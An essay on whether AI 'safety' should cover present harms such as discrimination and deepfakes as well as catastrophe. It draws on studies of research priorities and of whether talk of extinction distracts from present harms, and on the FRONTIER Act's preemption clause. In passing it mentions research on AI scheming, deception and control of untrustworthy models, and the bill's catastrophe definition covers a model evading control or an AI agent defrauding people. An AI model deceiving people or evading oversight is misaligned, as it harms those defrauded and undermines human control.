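A post on the academic blog Crooked Timber complained that the British summit's idea of safety left out people who had lost state benefits through AI errors, and refugees who had lost asylum claims because software mistranslated their testimony. The post exaggerated by placing the summit's concerns "hundreds of years from now", but its complaint does not depend on the date. Bristow and colleagues point out that reserving "safety" for extinction implies that discriminatory policing is not a safety matter for the people it affects.

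The definition of AI safety influences which researchers get funding and which experts governments consult. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Jacqueline Harding and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini therefore ask which definition would do the most good. Under what they call the Safety Conception, a research project belongs to the field if it aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. Under the Catastrophic Conception, the project must be mainly or exclusively about catastrophic harm from future systems.

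They prefer the broad conception, partly because the same research often applies to both kinds of harm. A language model can produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because its training text contained similar material. Under the narrow conception, what counts as "safety" research can also depend on how it is presented. Two teams might run similar experiments on a current model, but only the team that relates its results to future systems would be doing "safety" research.

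The review *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) reports a large amount of existing safety work on immediate problems with current systems. It also warns that people who doubt the extinction scenario may resist all safety measures if they associate them with that scenario.

The main argument for a narrow definition is that a broad one could dilute the work on catastrophe. An institute founded to study loss of control might end up spending its budget on phishing. Harding and Kirk-Giannini answer that research on catastrophic harm would lose only its automatic priority, and would still come first whenever it did more to reduce harm. They suspect that it usually would not. This is unlikely to reassure anyone who fears extinction, because nobody can demonstrate a small reduction in that risk. A qualifier such as "catastrophic AI safety" might be a simpler solution, since everyone could still use "AI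 safety" in the broad sense. Harding and Kirk-Giannini would probably still object, because they oppose a separate discipline for existential risk under any name.

Silva measured how much published research fits the narrow definition, using 69,290 papers accepted by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics between 2020 and 2025. Language models sorted the papers by title and abstract using Silva's definitions, first picking out 8,374 candidates and then examining those in more detail. Silva deliberately defined safety as AI companies' risk policies do, as concerning misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. On that definition, 2,182 papers counted as safety and 4,226 as ethics. Safety grew from 0.5% of accepted papers in 2020 to 6.4% in 2025, when it narrowly overtook ethics.

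Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. About 11% mention any harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of the ethics papers. The zero partly reflects Silva's definitions, which put most research on social bias in the ethics group, so a paper about chatbots treating Black users worse would usually count as ethics. Silva acknowledges this and also checked the vocabulary of all 254 papers that focused on race, whichever group they were in. Only three described the racial harm in safety terms, which is better evidence that researchers themselves separate racial harm from safety.

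Safety research names Black communities far less often than ethics research does, but not much less often than machine learning research in general. Only 77 papers in the whole collection name them, all of them in ethics. If safety papers did so as often as ethics papers, there would be about 40 such safety papers. At the rate of the whole collection, there would be two or three, or perhaps slightly more, because Silva did not check the papers outside the two groups for race.

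Silva also found surprisingly few safety papers on catastrophic risk, only 28, or 1.3%. Fourteen are about scheming and deception by AI systems, eleven test for dangerous capabilities, two are about controlling models that may be untrustworthy, and one is about biological risk. One would expect many more if fear of extinction dominated the field's research, but 72% of the papers are about interpretability (working out what happens inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) or training models to behave as intended.

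The 1.3% probably understates the interest in catastrophe. Some people study interpretability because they fear that a capable AI could deceive its testers, but Silva's categories record only a paper's topic. The study also leaves out preprints, workshops and company reports. Even so, the typical safety paper seems to be about how a model behaves, with no mention of victims or catastrophe in its abstract, and more than a third of the papers mention no harm of any kind.

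Silva notes that most safety frameworks from leading developers require the company to act when a model becomes dangerously capable in areas such as weapons or hacking, but have no equivalent trigger for discrimination. Nvidia's and Cohere's frameworks are exceptions. Under most of the others, a model could disadvantage Black job applicants on a large scale without triggering any safeguard. A company could reply that discrimination is already illegal, whereas few laws deal with an AI that escapes control. This is a fair reason for the frameworks to concentrate on catastrophe, provided that somebody enforces the discrimination laws.

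### Whether the ranking suits companies

Bender and Hanna believe that corporate laboratories talk about existential risk to turn regulators' attention towards imaginary scenarios and away from the products on sale. They recall that Sam Altman told Congress that AI could go "quite wrong", and that AI executives met President Biden in the summer of 2023 and made what Bender and Hanna call "toothless voluntary commitments".

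*AI Safety* (2024) infers from technology bosses' enthusiasm that the emerging idea of safety does not threaten their dominance. Racist predictive policing or software that keeps gig workers' pay low could flourish under the label "safe AI", which would give the companies a respectable "veneer".

Kak's version is stronger because it holds even if chief executives sincerely fear extinction, since their commercial incentives are the same either way. She asked why developers would change their products in ways that reduced their profits, and she called the companies' agreement to outside testing fragile until legislators made it binding. She also warned that the pursuit of ever larger models favours the few firms that control chips, cloud computing and data.

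Swoboda and colleagues doubt that companies gain much from frightening people. Industries with dangerous products usually play the danger down, as tobacco companies did, and a company that advertises a risk of extinction invites regulation. They also cite a 2024 complaint by OpenAI whistleblowers, who alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from warning regulators about safety risks. A company that wanted to publicise its technology's dangers would have little reason to do this.

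The industry also disagrees about extinction. According to The Living Library, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief scientist, called such fears "preposterously ridiculous", and Cohere's chief executive, Aidan Gomez, called the subject "an absurd use of our time". One of the Noema essay's four writers worked for Google, and Brookings discloses that Meta is one of its donors. A suspicious reader could conclude that companies benefit from dismissing extinction, because doing so spares their most powerful models from regulation. Commercial motives are therefore a poor guide to whether the risk is real, but a much better reason to distrust voluntary promises, whether about bioweapons or biased hiring.

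### People who refuse the choice

Bristow and colleagues find that, despite their quarrels, both sides support many of the same policies and think technology companies usually fail to take their responsibilities seriously. In *What Is AI Safety?*, Harding and Kirk-Giannini recommend that AI laboratories stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. They suggest that someone studying deception by AI systems should read the research on misinformation.

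Some people already take both present and speculative harms seriously. Nicholas Carlini's 2025 essay puts parole decisions and far more speculative dangers on a single range, and he worries about both ends. Andrea Miotti runs ControlAI, which campaigns against the development of superintelligence, so he could have used the ranking to justify leaving sexual deepfakes to others. He nevertheless testified about Grok to a Canadian parliamentary committee in 2026.

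## Whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms

According to the distraction claim, attention to existential risk takes attention or resources away from present harms. AI ethics critics make this claim far more often than people in AI safety make the reverse complaint. It is a claim about cause and effect, so it could be true even in a year when attention to deepfakes and biased software rises, provided that it would have risen faster without the talk of extinction. It also combines three claims that need separate evidence:

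1. People who hear about extinction worry less about present harms.
2. Funders and researchers move money and effort from present harms to extinction.
3. Lawmakers who spend time on catastrophe pass fewer, later or weaker laws against present harms.

### Fixed and growing pools

Häggström points out that talk of extinction could in principle either reduce or increase attention to present harms. Suppose AI safety gets 20 units of attention and AI ethics gets 80. If the total is fixed at 100 and safety gains 10, ethics drops to 70. But alarming news about AI may make people take the whole subject more seriously. If the total grows to 115 while safety gains 10, ethics rises to 85, because the total grew by more than safety did.

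Worry, grant money and legislative time are probably limited in different ways. People can start worrying about extinction and still worry about scams, but a foundation has a limited amount to give each year and a legislature has a limited number of sitting days. Evidence that total worry can grow is therefore a poor guide to whether attention to extinction takes grants and laws away from present harms.

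Critics rarely spell out how the distraction is supposed to happen, so Swoboda and colleagues reconstructed the argument from editorials, blog posts and interviews. Its first premise is that talk of existential risk has four effects:

- Hype and investment in AI increase.
- Technology executives dominate policy debates while arguing for self-regulation.
- AI companies steer public discussion towards future risks.
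- Political leaders concentrate their bills on possible future systems.

The second premise is that if the talk has these effects, it distracts from present harms.

Swoboda and colleagues find both premises weak. Funding for generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the boom than fear of extinction, and that the boom then made people more afraid. Executives in other industries have dominated policy debates without invoking extinction. Companies also respond when their current products embarrass them. When Google's Gemini produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures, its chief executive called them "unacceptable" and the company took the feature offline. Against the second premise, they argue that attention to one risk does not always reduce attention to another. They concede some trade-offs. For example, people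 worried about current models may want to remove bias and toxicity from training data, while people worried about superintelligence may think that work is useless.

However, the reconstruction includes a claim about executives' dominance that a critic doesn't need. If a foundation moves a grant from work on bias to work on extinction, work on present harms loses money whether or not executives are dominant.

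### Public concern

The earliest evidence is from 2023, when two open letters in the spring put extinction in the news. Grunewald compared several measures of attention before, during and after the surge in coverage. Afterwards, people searched Google for AI ethics advocates and organisations about as often as before, or more often, and critics such as Whittaker and Bender gained Twitter followers faster. Grunewald also fitted a simple causal model to search data starting in January 2022. A rise of one standard deviation in interest in existential risk went with a fall of 0.3 standard deviations in interest in copyright and an equal rise in interest in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Most of the other effects were indistinguishable from zero.

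ChatGPT was a few months old at the time and GPT-4 came out that March, so interest in almost everything about AI was rising. Häggström thinks the results point "quite clearly" to a net gain for AI ethics that year, but he accepts that they cannot establish the cause. The same pattern would appear if the total pool of attention were growing or if ChatGPT had raised interest in both fields. Grunewald, who works in AI governance and is closer to the safety side, considered each piece of evidence weak on its own.

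An experiment can avoid this problem by randomly assigning who hears about extinction, and Friedrich ran one in 2023. According to Häggström, people who had first encountered AI safety concerns were more supportive of tackling problems in AI ethics. Häggström does not give the size of the effect and treats the result as preliminary.

The most detailed test is *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), by Hoes and Gilardi, two political scientists in Zurich. They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans, then 3,000 people split evenly between Britain and the United States, then another 4,800 Americans. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate risks or its benefits, while a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite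 real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the answers. Depending on the study, participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how much they would matter.

In the first and third studies, the extinction headlines raised participants' ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. Ratings of its capability to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing multiple hypotheses. Participants in the third study rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones, and about equally serious if they happened.

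The second study found some sign of distraction. Reading about extinction lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, though after the same correction the P value was 0.051, just above the usual cut-off of 0.05. The third study, designed partly to replicate the first two, found a rise of 0.11 points that was indistinguishable from zero. Its P value implies a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, so the result is compatible with a fall of about 0.2 points but not with one of 0.4. This is fairly good evidence against a large effect on public concern, but a small one remains possible.

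Mowshowitz went further in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*, writing that Hoes had checked the distraction claim and that it "simply is not true". Hoes's own wording in the University of Zurich's announcement was more careful and fits the mixed results better. She said that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of alertness to present problems.

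The experiment also didn't test whether stories about extinction displace stories about present harms. The control group read nothing, so the experiment compared news about extinction with no news at all. A critic might accept every result and still object that an editor ran the extinction story instead of one about wrongful arrests, and that the newspaper's readers didn't know what they had missed.

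If extinction and present harms compete for public concern, present harms seem to be ahead. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, argue that campaigns based on extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, partly because people avoid thinking about death. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern about AI rises when the message is about jobs, relationships or mental health. They wanted to find out which messages work, so they did not test whether one kind of worry displaces another. But their advice would lead campaigners for AI regulation to talk more about mundane harms.

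### Money and research

Surveys don't show how money is spent, and there is much less evidence on funding. Grunewald looked at grants from the Ford and MacArthur foundations, two major funders of AI ethics organisations. The Algorithmic Justice League, AI for the People and the Distributed AI Research Institute all received major grants in 2023, some well after extinction had become a prominent subject. That November, ten American philanthropies promised more than $200 million for work on present harms, without saying when they would spend it.

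These grants make a sudden collapse in funding implausible. They do not rule out a slower shift, because foundations can take longer than a few months to change their priorities. They also do not show what the same organisations would have received if nobody had mentioned extinction. Silva's count of conference papers, in which safety narrowly overtook ethics in 2025, has a similar limitation, because safety's share could have grown at the expense of ethics or any other machine learning topic.

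The claim is most plausible for a single funder with a fixed budget. A donor who ranks causes by what extra effort achieves, and who becomes convinced that extinction is likely, has a reason to move money away from work on bias. Whether this harms AI ethics overall depends on where the donor's money was going before and whether other donors replace it.

### Lawmakers' time

Two well-known American laws make a poor test of whether talk of extinction draws attention from present harms. The federal Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including deepfakes. It also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed that September, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish their plans for managing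 catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents. The deepfake law came first, and different legislatures passed the two laws, so work on one did not take legislators' time from the other.

The Take It Down Act itself gave platforms a year to set up their removal process, so that duty was not yet in force when Grok users began publicly generating digitally undressed images of women at the end of 2025.

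California in 2024 is a better test because the same governor decided on both kinds of bill. Swoboda and colleagues note that Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes and other fake content and vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. He worried that the vetoed bill would burden the state's AI companies, and he argued that it overlooked smaller, specialised models that could be just as disruptive. This is the opposite of what we would expect if the distraction claim were true. Still, legislators had already spent time on the vetoed bill that they might have spent on something else.

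Federal politicians also continued to address present harms after the open letters of 2023. President Biden's executive order covered many of them, and members of Congress introduced bipartisan bills on deepfakes, election interference and workers' rights. The order is better evidence than the bills, since introducing a bill is easy. The British AI Safety Summit best fits the claim that talk of extinction draws attention from present harms, since three of its four roundtables on risk were about subjects related to existential risk. The organisers said that existing international processes and national governments were better placed to handle harms such as bias and misinformation. This is reasonable for an international meeting, but it helps people harmed by biased software only if their own governments act.

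### The FRONTIER Act

A law about catastrophe could also harm people now by overriding laws that protect them. In July 2026 Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives. The bill would require large developers to publish plans for managing catastrophic risk and to undergo yearly audits. It would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would also preempt, or override, some state laws.

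The bill's definition of catastrophe is much broader than the one that sets the threshold at a tenth of humanity. It defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable risk that a model will materially contribute to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve help with a weapon, a model evading control, or a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight. Theft by deception counts, so an AI agent that defrauded people of $2 billion in one incident could cause a "catastrophe" that most AI safety writers would call mundane. Ordinary scams are far too small to qualify. All the AI-related losses reported to the FBI for 2025 came to $893 million, which would be below the threshold even if one agent had stolen it all in a single incident.

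Section 9 lists the state laws that the bill would displace. States could no longer impose new substantive obligations on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risks, outside auditing of how developers manage those risks, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Trahan's office gives SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as examples of laws the clause targets. All three concern the safety of frontier models, so the bill conflicts most directly with state laws that also address catastrophic risk.

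Most state laws against mundane harms would remain in force. States could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers, and could use consumer protection, civil rights, privacy and criminal law to regulate people and businesses that use AI. They could also protect children from sexual content and encouragement to self-harm, and set rules for their own agencies' use of AI. For example, a state could still prosecute someone who makes a deepfake of a neighbour, or stop an insurer from relying on a discriminatory model.

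The bill's weak point is its clause on incident reporting. The clauses on disclosure and auditing refer to catastrophic risk throughout, but this one covers "safety or security incidents involving an AI model", including "material failure of a safety mitigation". If a state required developers to tell regulators whenever an image generator's filter against undressing adults failed, a company could argue that the bill forbids the requirement. A court might well read the clause more narrowly, but the wording makes the company's argument plausible. The bill's definition of a developer also extends beyond the largest companies. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) has also warned about drafting problems in what is meant to be a narrow provision.

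ARI also objects that state laws would lose their force at once, while the federal system of private assessors would take years to set up. Under the bill, large developers would have at least a year before they had to publish their plans. In *AI #179 Part 2*, written before he had read the bill in full, Mowshowitz was "loathe to accept permanent preemption" because the states could not step in if the federal official in charge had no interest in enforcing the law. These gaps would mostly weaken protection against catastrophe, even though the bill is about catastrophic risk.

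The bill grew out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported on in June. The draft also dealt with fraud deterrence and the workforce, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The sponsors then introduced the part about catastrophe as a separate bill, without the fraud provisions. DLA Piper notes that the draft had taken such provisions from other bipartisan bills. Congress can still pass those bills separately, so the narrower bill may not be a case of catastrophe drawing attention from fraud.

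The narrower bill also threatens fewer state laws. Trahan's office said the June draft would have overridden a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, the Washington Examiner reported in *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. That law would probably survive under the FRONTIER Act, because the bill covers training disclosures only where they relate to catastrophic risk.

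Fear of extinction does not seem to drive preemption. In May 2025 a House committee had already approved a moratorium on state AI laws, and its chairman told Privacy Daily that the wording came from Obernolte and members of the House AI task force. The chairman argued that the country needed a single standard. Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain*, similarly describes a patchwork of state rules as costly and confusing. Some people who do fear catastrophe oppose preemption. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised the June draft's attention to loss of control but opposed overriding the states, according to a story on ArcaMax.

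The FRONTIER Act has three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and in September LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) listed no further action. On 17 September, Saxena (2026) reported in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that none of the eleven had reached the House floor, so none had yet taken floor time from another. A long debate on the FRONTIER Act could still delay a vote on fraud or deepfakes.
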